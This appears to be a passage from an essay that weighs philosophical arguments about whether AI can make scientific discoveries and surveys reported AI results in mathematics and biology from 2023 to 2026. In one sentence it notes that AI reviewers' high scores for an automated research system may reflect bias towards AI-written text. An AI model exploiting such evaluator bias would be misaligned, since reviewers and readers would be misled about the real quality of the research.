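Zahavy considers the reply that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory. He answers that the search passed through more complicated theories first, so a system that favours simpler theories might have added a planet, Vulcan, to Newton's theory instead. Suppose that Newton's theory with Vulcan takes 1,050 bits to write down, the finished theory of relativity takes 1,030, and every half-finished version takes over 1,100. A system that accepts only immediate improvements will keep Vulcan, but one that compares finished theories will switch to relativity. This is a difficulty for some search methods, but it doesn't show that no learner could overcome it.

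### Whether the jump needs a body

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. His reason was that classical physics could not explain the radiation of hot bodies, and no bodily sensation was involved. Planck is a weaker example of discovery without data. Although Balani and Panda write that there was no dataset to compress, they also write that observations decisively contradicted the classical law and that Planck's formula reproduced the measured spectrum.

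They also describe two other replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, so his derivation shows that another route exists but not that anyone would have found it without knowing them in advance. Farmer suggests that recognising two known structures as the same may not need physical experience, and that the equivalence principle may be an example.

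Balani and Panda still think language models face no physical consequence for being wrong that would force them to give up a rule. They argue that a model with fixed weights can't face one. Even if such a consequence is necessary, their argument doesn't cover systems that change their weights or their plans when a test fails.

Zahavy's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, but denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He thinks simulated worlds in which an AI can act might supply the missing experience. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes something similar, a language model that can use a separate module to imagine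 a scene while it reasons. So even if Zahavy is right about simulation, the limit he has found applies to text-only models and may not apply to other machine-learning systems.

### Recombining known parts

Zahavy says that one automated research system, the AI Scientist, merely recombines existing concepts. Much human discovery also does this. In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity:

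- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, such as a new opening in chess.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Geometry without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines is an example.

General relativity was transformational, but Einstein built it largely from existing parts. By Zahavy's own account, these included Ernst Mach's ideas about inertia, the mathematics of curved spaces (which Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with), and Max von Laue's way of describing energy and momentum. The fact that a system only recombines existing ideas is therefore a poor reason to deny that it can make discoveries. A thousand known ideas form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are worthless,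 so the skill lies in choosing among them.

Programs can also change rules. Zahavy grants that current systems could in theory find a mistaken assumption by trying different subsets of axioms. He lists seven principles behind general relativity, which have only 128 subsets. But this works only if the right principles are already on the list, and Einstein had to propose the equivalence principle before it could be included. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for transformational creativity, although Boden's categories don't themselves imply that a machine can't achieve it.

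### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, contrast AI's use of past data with the human ability to form theories about what might be possible. A person can hold a belief that lacks support in the existing data, or even conflicts with it, and then look for new evidence. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry and regard it as essential for new knowledge.

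They imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633. They argue that it would label Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun delusional, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre. *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) similarly argues that rare ideas hardly ever appear in models' output, because models give most of their probability to a few common continuations and software often discards the rest. It concludes that scientific breakthroughs are "currently out of reach".

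A text made of common words can still be new. If a model writes 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 10^30. This shows that the wording can be new, which Felin and Holweg accept, but not that the idea is. A model's probabilities also depend on the preceding text. The 1633 model might give "the Earth moves" a low probability after a general question and a much higher one after a page of calculations that support it. How often a claim appears in the training text therefore doesn't determine what a model will output after a particular argument, though McCoy and colleagues' work on ciphers shows that frequency can bias the output.

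Felin and Holweg's main historical example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. Lord Kelvin also dismissed the idea. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built, and flew in 1903, nine weeks after Samuel Langley's attempt failed in public.

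The Wrights relied heavily on data too. They watched how birds turned, studied the records of the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, and found that some of his figures for lift were too high. They differed from LeConte mainly in which data they considered relevant. The example is good evidence that a causal theory helps people decide what to measure, but weaker evidence that discovery requires beliefs that go against the data.

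A researcher can also test an unlikely idea without believing it. If flight has a 1% chance of success and success is worth $1 million, a $1,000 test has an expected return of $10,000. A machine whose beliefs exactly matched the evidence could run the test for the same reason. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose the example of flight with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance which unsupported beliefs are delusions. They also limit their claim to AI up to 2024 and accept that future systems might reproduce the human abilities they describe.

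### Generating and testing candidates

Felin and Holweg claim that language models can't generate new knowledge except through "random flukes". But with a reliable test for right answers, people can find flukes systematically by having a model make many attempts and testing each one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer, and five million have a 99% chance.

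Keeping partial successes helps far more. Suppose a solution needs four improvements, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Finding all four at once would take about a trillion attempts on average. If a test can detect each improvement and the system builds on it, the average falls to 4,000. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that human creativity works in a similar way, through blind variation and selective retention.

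This process can take a model well beyond its training data. In one case, a language model wrote rules for packing items into bins, a program scored them, and the best rules went back into the prompt, for about a million rounds. After the early rounds, the model was improving on rules that no person had written. Its training still mattered because it made useful changes likely enough to find. If the chance of a useful change were one in 10^30, no practical number of attempts would be enough.

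The method also needs a test that is quick and hard to game. A program can score a packing rule almost at once, whereas Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun came years after Einstein had finished his theory. The need for such a test is a better argument for Zahavy's position than the lack of an error signal in training. It implies that a discovery's difficulty depends partly on how easy it is to check, which similarity to the training data doesn't measure.

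### Old concepts and new findings

Some philosophers worry that machine learning contains too much human theory. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning can't infer anything without conceptual or theoretical resources, much as the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner has an inductive bias. If designers must build in existing concepts, the results may never go beyond them.

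In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion (2025) calls this the Concept-free Design Argument and finds versions of it in the work of Ratti and Boge. Its premises are that strong novelty is a change in scientists' concepts and that a model designed with existing concepts doesn't cause significant change of this kind.

Against the second premise, Champion argues that a label can identify something without explaining it. Scientists can mark where earthquake aftershocks occurred and train a model on those labels while the relationship between aftershocks and the main shock remains an open question. Against the first, she describes several ways in which a result can be strongly novel:

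| Kind of novelty | What changes | Champion's example |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | An idea that seemed useless turns out to be useful, or the reverse | A search program designed an optics experiment that produced ten-dimensional entanglement, when physicists expected at most nine |
| Blindness reduction | Scientists become less uncertain about whether an idea is useful | A neural network predicted aftershock locations with an AUC of 0.849, against 0.583 for existing theory |
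| Elimination of deep ignorance | Scientists become aware of a truth they had never considered | A model of judges' decisions led researchers to link a well-groomed appearance with release before trial |
| Conceptual change | Scientists' concepts change | Neural networks might form useful categories unlike human ones, though the evidence is still weak |
| Learning independent of local theory | The result doesn't rest on the theory that defines or explains the thing studied | An algorithm sorted galaxies into ten new classes using 49 measured attributes |

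These examples are good evidence against the claim that machine learning can only add detail to existing theories. They are weaker evidence that a machine can discover something alone, because people chose the problems and interpreted the results. Champion does this deliberately because she is interested in what people and machines achieve together. The optics program worked by searching through possible designs, so it shows the value of search more than of learned patterns.

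### Discovery as crossing a gap

Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the idea that a discoverer needs particular mental capacities. They define discovery as revealing a gap in knowledge or bridging a known one. The palaeontologists who found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, bridged a known gap. The farmers who unearthed pieces of China's Terracotta Army while digging a well did neither, so Duede and Friedman don't count them as discoverers.

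They argue against three supposed requirements: competence in the field, awareness of its limits, and broad knowledge of the subject. Their main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student who in 1967 noticed an odd, regular signal on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She couldn't explain it but kept collecting data, and the signal turned out to come from the first known pulsar.

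The example may overstate how little competence discovery needs, since a doctoral student in radio astronomy knows much more about telescopes than a farmer does about archaeology. But it is still a problem for the simple argument. Bell Burnell noticed the signal because it differed from what the recorder usually showed. A machine that has learned the usual pattern can flag such differences in the same way, so fitting patterns can help to find exceptions.

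Their definition leaves some cases unclear. They say a calculator doesn't make discoveries because it only speeds up work on problems that people can already solve in principle, but people could also in principle have found the bin-packing rule by trying programs by hand. The definition is also mainly about who or what deserves credit. Accepting it would make "AI can't discover" false in some cases, but it wouldn't help predict which differences from its training data a given system can handle.

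### Correlations and experiments

In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) argues that larger models can master any pattern in their training distribution but learn only correlations. Scientists also need to know what happens when they change something (an intervention) and what would have happened if things had been different (a counterfactual). This hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

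A small example shows why correlations aren't enough. Suppose that X and Y are each 0 or 1, that each value occurs half the time, and that X and Y are always equal. Either X causes Y or Y causes X. Write do(X = 1) for an experiment in which someone sets X to 1:

| | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 0.5 |

No amount of passively collected data can distinguish the two possibilities, but one experiment can. Ben-David and colleagues' proofs about unlabelled target data work similarly. This limit on passive data applies to people as much as to machines.

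Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either. If half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of patients and stop the other half from recovering. Scientists need further assumptions to choose between these explanations, and so would an AI.

The argument applies less clearly to language models, because their training text describes many experiments and they can learn about many interventions second-hand. To answer questions that no one has tested, they would need new experiments. Duraisamy likewise proposes an AI that tests its hypotheses in simulations and laboratories and learns from the results. His argument is therefore a good one against discovery from static data alone, but not against discovery by machines in general.

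Duraisamy also holds that human judgement will always be indispensable, partly because of Gödel's theorem that consistent formal systems of a certain strength can't prove some truths. This argument is less convincing, because the theorem doesn't show that people are free of the same limit, and he himself argues that experiments can supply what formal reasoning can't.

### Learning from few examples

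François Chollet, an AI researcher, offered a different standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

On this definition, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise skill by adding training data. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while leading language models in early 2024 had trained on some 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because children also learn from sight, touch and action.

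Chollet designed puzzles called ARC to test this ability. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Zahavy regards ARC as a test of abduction, because there are too few examples for statistics and no stated rule to deduce from, but says it leaves out the kind of physical imagination Einstein used.

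Chollet's definition makes the difference between people and machines a matter of degree. It also separates intelligence from discovery, because a system that finds a new theorem after a million failed attempts may be inefficient, but the theorem is still new.

### What would count against each premise

Several of these premises are empirical, and one can say what evidence would count against them:

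| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Models repeat the most common view (Felin and Holweg) | A model rejects a common answer when the evidence favours a rare one |
| New physical axioms need bodily simulation (Zahavy) | A text-only model proposes a principle absent from its training text, and experiments confirm it |
| Training on static data yields only correlations (Duraisamy) | A model without access to experiments reliably predicts the results of new kinds of intervention |
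| Existing concepts in a model's design prevent conceptual change (Ratti and Boge) | A model trained on existing labels leads scientists to replace those labels |
| Machines need far more experience than people (a common use of Chollet's measure) | A system learns unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as people do, with comparable prior knowledge |

Step 2 of the simple argument is partly a definition of discovery. Zahavy's claim could also become untestable if his supporters called every success "deduction" or "recombination" afterwards, so they would have to say beforehand what would count as a jump.

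*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two. The researchers tested 14 models on 259 problems in which the usual way of completing a structure broke a stated constraint and only one other structure was correct. Several models correctly rejected the usual answer, which is evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what is common. But the researchers supplied the constraints, so the models didn't have to discover that the usual answer was wrong, and the last two steps remain untested.

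*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to assess whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on material up to 1911 could derive general relativity. Developers have begun to build models with similar cutoffs. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes one called Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Its developers hope to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

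Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy, provided that neither the training text nor the questions contained later knowledge. Failure would be harder to interpret, because even the larger corpus would only be enough to train a model comparable to GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current systems. A failure could therefore reflect the model's size and training rather than a limit on what machines can discover.

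## What AI's mathematical and scientific discoveries show

Models trained only on old text are still weak, but models trained on recent text have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These solutions show that a trained model can produce results absent from its training data, but not how far the results lay from that data or whether anyone could have predicted them.

### Proposing and checking

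Discovery systems that generate and test candidates differ in their checker, which can be a scoring program, a proof assistant or an experiment.

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, is a well-documented case. It found the bin-packing rules mentioned earlier, and it also searched for large cap sets. Take all lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set contains no three different lists whose digits add up to a multiple of three in every position. For n = 2 there are nine lists, and the largest cap sets have four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, far too many to try every combination. FunSearch works like this:

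1. A person writes a short program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that keeps the set valid.
2. A language model writes the function that assigns the priorities.
3. A computer runs the program and scores the function by the size of the resulting set.
4. A database stores the best functions, and the next prompt shows the model some of them and asks for a better one.

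For n = 8, this produced a cap set of 512 lists, exceeding the previous record of 496. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and only the prompts changed.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, edits whole programs in a similar loop. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 7 × 7 = 49.

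Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can score. A proof assistant such as Lean can check these proofs. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program can verify every step. It verifies the theorem as written. Because this may differ from the theorem its author had in mind, as Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, someone still has to compare the two.

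Much less is public about the systems behind the 2026 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 open problems, and found that only ten of the results came with their prompts. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that allows 100 to 2,000 attempts, compared with about a million for FunSearch, so blind trial and error can't explain most of these results. The model's proposals must have been good to begin with, perhaps because reinforcement learning had already made its own earlier attempts part of its training distribution.

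### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a network in which each point needs one of k colours, and each link has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if a contradiction appears.

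The conjecture is about games where the best colouring breaks a few rules. For any small positive ε and δ, and enough colours, it states that the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly):

- Some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules.
- No colouring obeys more than a share δ of them.

The conjecture has consequences for many other problems, including Max Cut, where the goal is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known efficient method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

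Attempts to prove such results usually encode each colour as a long string of bits, then test the string by reading a few positions. The standard encoding, the long code, records the value of every yes-or-no function of the colour, so ten colours need strings of 2^10 = 1,024 bits. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and different from both the long code and the known "short code". The paper also proved the best possible hardness results for Max Cut and related problems without using the conjecture.

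This is good evidence that the proof contains a new idea, because the code is central to the argument and Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well. But she wrote on the night of the release, when almost nobody had understood the proof, and she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. A clearer version may reveal a link to known work, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. People were also making progress, and according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

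### An operator without invariant subspaces

In December 2026 Anthropic released a short paper, credited to its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Such a Hilbert space extends ordinary space, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator moves the points of the space, preserving sums and multiples and never stretching a length by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator moves none of its points outside it.

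In finitely many dimensions (two or more), the answer is yes, because every complex matrix has a direction that it only rescales. With infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no such direction. The shift

S(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = (0, x₁, x₂, …)

is an example, but it still has an invariant subspace, the set of all sequences that begin with zero. Claude built an operator with none, using many small shifting blocks coupled together.

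*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean version of the proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and confirmed that the Lean statement matches the original problem. As a control, the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof failed, as it should, because without that word every operator T has an invariant subspace. For any non-zero point x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form such a subspace.

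Per Enflo and C. J. Read published operators of the kind Claude found in the 1980s, but for Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A specialist would therefore have known what to look for and had worked examples to study. However, nobody had found one for a Hilbert space in the four decades since, and two preprints from 2023, one of them also by Enflo, argued that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. A model that repeated the latest published claims would have given the wrong answer. Claude's result is a counterexample to the worry behind Felin and Holweg's imagined model of 1633, though a model has an advantage in mathematics because proof alone can settle a dispute.

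### Counting the results of 2026

These two results are among many. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and notes that it used ideas from a distant field, although people improved on the result within weeks. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

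djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Using a ranking avoids the bias of listing only successes, though it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

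The count is also evidence against a popular explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is often a single object, so a search with a good checker might find it without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372 (21%). Gowers (2026) had already rejected the same explanation in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He couldn't give a precise rule for which problems the models solve, and tried instead to rule out bad explanations.

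### How close the proofs are to earlier work

It is hard to say how much of a new proof is original, because every proof uses earlier mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different part of mathematics. The solutions also used a paper he had written with Sabine Braun and a later extension by Hannah Alpert. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) records that he was stunned, called the solutions deeply creative, and thought the two problems could hardly be more different.

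Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another October result showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper proved a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers in a set have a given property), but described its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Even so, Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving this bound without also proving the full hypothesis.

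These cases suggest that the usual similarity measures would misjudge a proof's novelty. Comparing topics would make Sauer's trick look remote from at least one of the two problems, although the method was already in print. The Unique Games paper would look close to earlier work if judged by citations, because it cites so much of it, even though its central code was new to an expert. The relevant similarity is again that of method, which is hard to measure.

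Sometimes a problem that AI resolves already has a published solution. One team ran an agent based on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open on a website of Erdős's problems. It resolved 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a known proof to recombining known techniques in ways that count as real research, and note that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Bloom, who runs that website, says many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance problem, which many papers had addressed.

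Expert judgement is the best measure available. In the second round of First Proof, a test using problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, thirty referees graded 39 AI solutions and considered novelty as well as correctness. Such grading is subjective, and people have to repeat it for every new system.

One could instead define a proof's distance by the model's chance of finding it. A proof that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts would be about 10 bits away, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. But this distance is calculated from how often the model succeeds, so it can't explain or predict the model's failures.

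### Theorems and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis illustrates the difference with one of his own preprints. He says its real innovation was the language that made the main theorem possible, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. Other mathematicians later used that language in a 700-page book. A count of solved problems would include the theorem but not the definitions.

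The medallists' statement is about the purpose of mathematics, so it isn't evidence of a limit on what models can find. But it affects what the count can show about transformational creativity, Boden's term for changes to the rules of a field. The correctness of the proofs doesn't show how useful their ideas will be elsewhere. The code in the Unique Games proof, for example, might become a standard tool or might be useful only there. In an update two days after his first post, Aaronson wrote that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they came to understand them.

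### Success rates that count failures

Tao has also pointed out that companies announce successes and seldom failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried others without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but he did not say how many.

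Some test results do include failures. AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose in August 2026 as the hardest and most interesting still open on his website. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean.

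| Test | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 (9%), including partial solutions |
| An earlier agent, on formalised Erdős statements | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, four other models | 68 each | 0 |
| First Proof, second round, best model | 10 | 6 or 7 |

The rates depend heavily on how people chose the problems. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that its author had not published, but an open problem may not have a short proof. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports the score of six or seven. FrontierMath Erdős may also understate mathematical skill, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean.

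Low scores on FrontierMath Erdős were a poor guide to later results. If the problems were equally hard, a model with a 4.3% chance of solving each would fail all 68 about 5% of the time, so a score of zero suggests a true rate below about 4%. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 (25%) as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, whereas the scores measured what particular models could do for $300. Someone who used the scores to judge how far the problems were beyond AI would have been badly wrong within about two months.

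OpenAI's success rate also appears to have been higher on famous problems than on others. The release includes solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important. If all 500 were among the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, it solved 18% of them and about 8% of the rest. The similarity hypothesis would predict a difference in this direction, because famous problems have more related literature. But OpenAI may have put more effort into them. It says, for example, that the result about the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure.

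### Proteins, enzymes and other laboratory results

In laboratory science, results are checked by experiment, which is slower and harder to interpret than checking a proof in Lean. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate, testing 26 independent designs gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds.

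This 11% rate is useful because a failed design wastes only one test. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result isn't due to the language model alone. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. The rate also doesn't measure how far the designs were from known proteins. Finding out would require comparing each design with its closest natural relative and checking whether success fell with distance, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for proteins and ligands.

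Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, describes another case, in which roughly 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours. They identified an uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with repeating sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The sequences were already on record, but the agents were the first to recognise that they belonged together. People did all the biochemical work and haven't yet found out what the system does. On Duede and Friedman's account, the agents revealed a gap in knowledge that nobody has yet bridged.

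### The case against "AI scientists"

Some developers claim that their systems can carry out a whole scientific project alone. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that such systems are useful collaborators but dispute that they are autonomous. In the cases they review, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and decided what counted as success.

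They also argue that published papers are a biased source of training data, because scientists rarely write down failed experiments or practical know-how. In one study they cite, a model trained on unpublished failed reactions beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. This is good evidence that the missing records matter, and it shows that a model can learn from them if given them, so the gap isn't a permanent limit on machine learning.

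Another objection is that training on people's preferences pushes models towards consensus. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged in meaning. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get variety by using several models, although agreement alone doesn't show that the shared hypotheses were bad.

Their most general argument is that statistical learning generalises to new samples from the training distribution, while the most important discoveries are out-of-distribution events. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that established theory ruled out for crystals. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded it, but this is a guess, since learning the usual pattern can also help to spot exceptions, as in the pulsar example.

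Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant checks a proof within seconds. But a checker can only select from what a model proposes, so fast checking wouldn't help if training on the literature stopped models from proposing ideas that depart from it. The mathematical results therefore count against the general argument about distributions, but not against the narrower point that experiments are slow, costly and ambiguous. In chemistry, a synthesis can take months, so a model gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

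The choice of checker matters for automated research too. Torres describes ScientistTwo, a Google system whose papers received higher scores from AI reviewers than did human papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Those scores may reflect a bias in AI reviewers towards AI-written text rather than better research, so they are much weaker evidence than a proof or a laboratory test.

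### Tests with a cut-off date

Results on open problems already amount to a kind of cut-off test, with a very recent date. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by the end of October had a published knowledge cut-off later than June 2026, and all the solutions to its 68 problems came after that, so none of the models could have memorised one. Asking whether every operator has an invariant subspace also doesn't hint at the answer, as a question about falling lifts might if a model with a 1911 cut-off were asked for general relativity. However, people posed all 68 questions, so the test doesn't show whether models can discover new ones.

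*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether similarity could predict later discoveries. The team trained a simple word-embedding model only on abstracts published before a given year, and repeated this for many different years. Each time, they ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, and picked the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied for this use. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to study one of these as a randomly chosen unstudied material.

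Here, similarity in past text forecast which materials researchers would choose to study, not which would work well. Researchers often choose materials similar to the ones they know. The method also ranks candidates for a purpose that someone has already named.

Most recorded forecasts of AI's 2026 results were experts' impressions, and many were wrong. In January, Gasarch thought that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. One of the problems OpenAI solved in August was about Ramsey numbers, and Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see it settled in his lifetime. These forecasts don't test whether statistical similarity to training data predicts generalisation, because nobody used a similarity measure to make them.

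In a proper test, researchers would fix a list of problems, score each by its similarity to earlier literature, and publish a forecast before any model tries them. The data for a retrospective version partly exist. With 17 solved and 51 unsolved problems, a score with no predictive value would have an AUC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08, so only a value above roughly 0.66 would be clear evidence that similarity helps predict success. With OpenAI's 372 successes and some 3,600 failures, a value of 0.53 would be enough, but only if the company published the full list. The twelve "Millennium Problems for biology" are too few for such statistics, but an ordinary laboratory can check each answer within days to weeks.

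The difficulty of the problems would complicate any such comparison. A large literature gives a model more methods to draw on, but it may exist because many people tried to solve the problem and failed. Researchers would need to compare problems on which people had spent similar effort and record how much computing time the model used on each.
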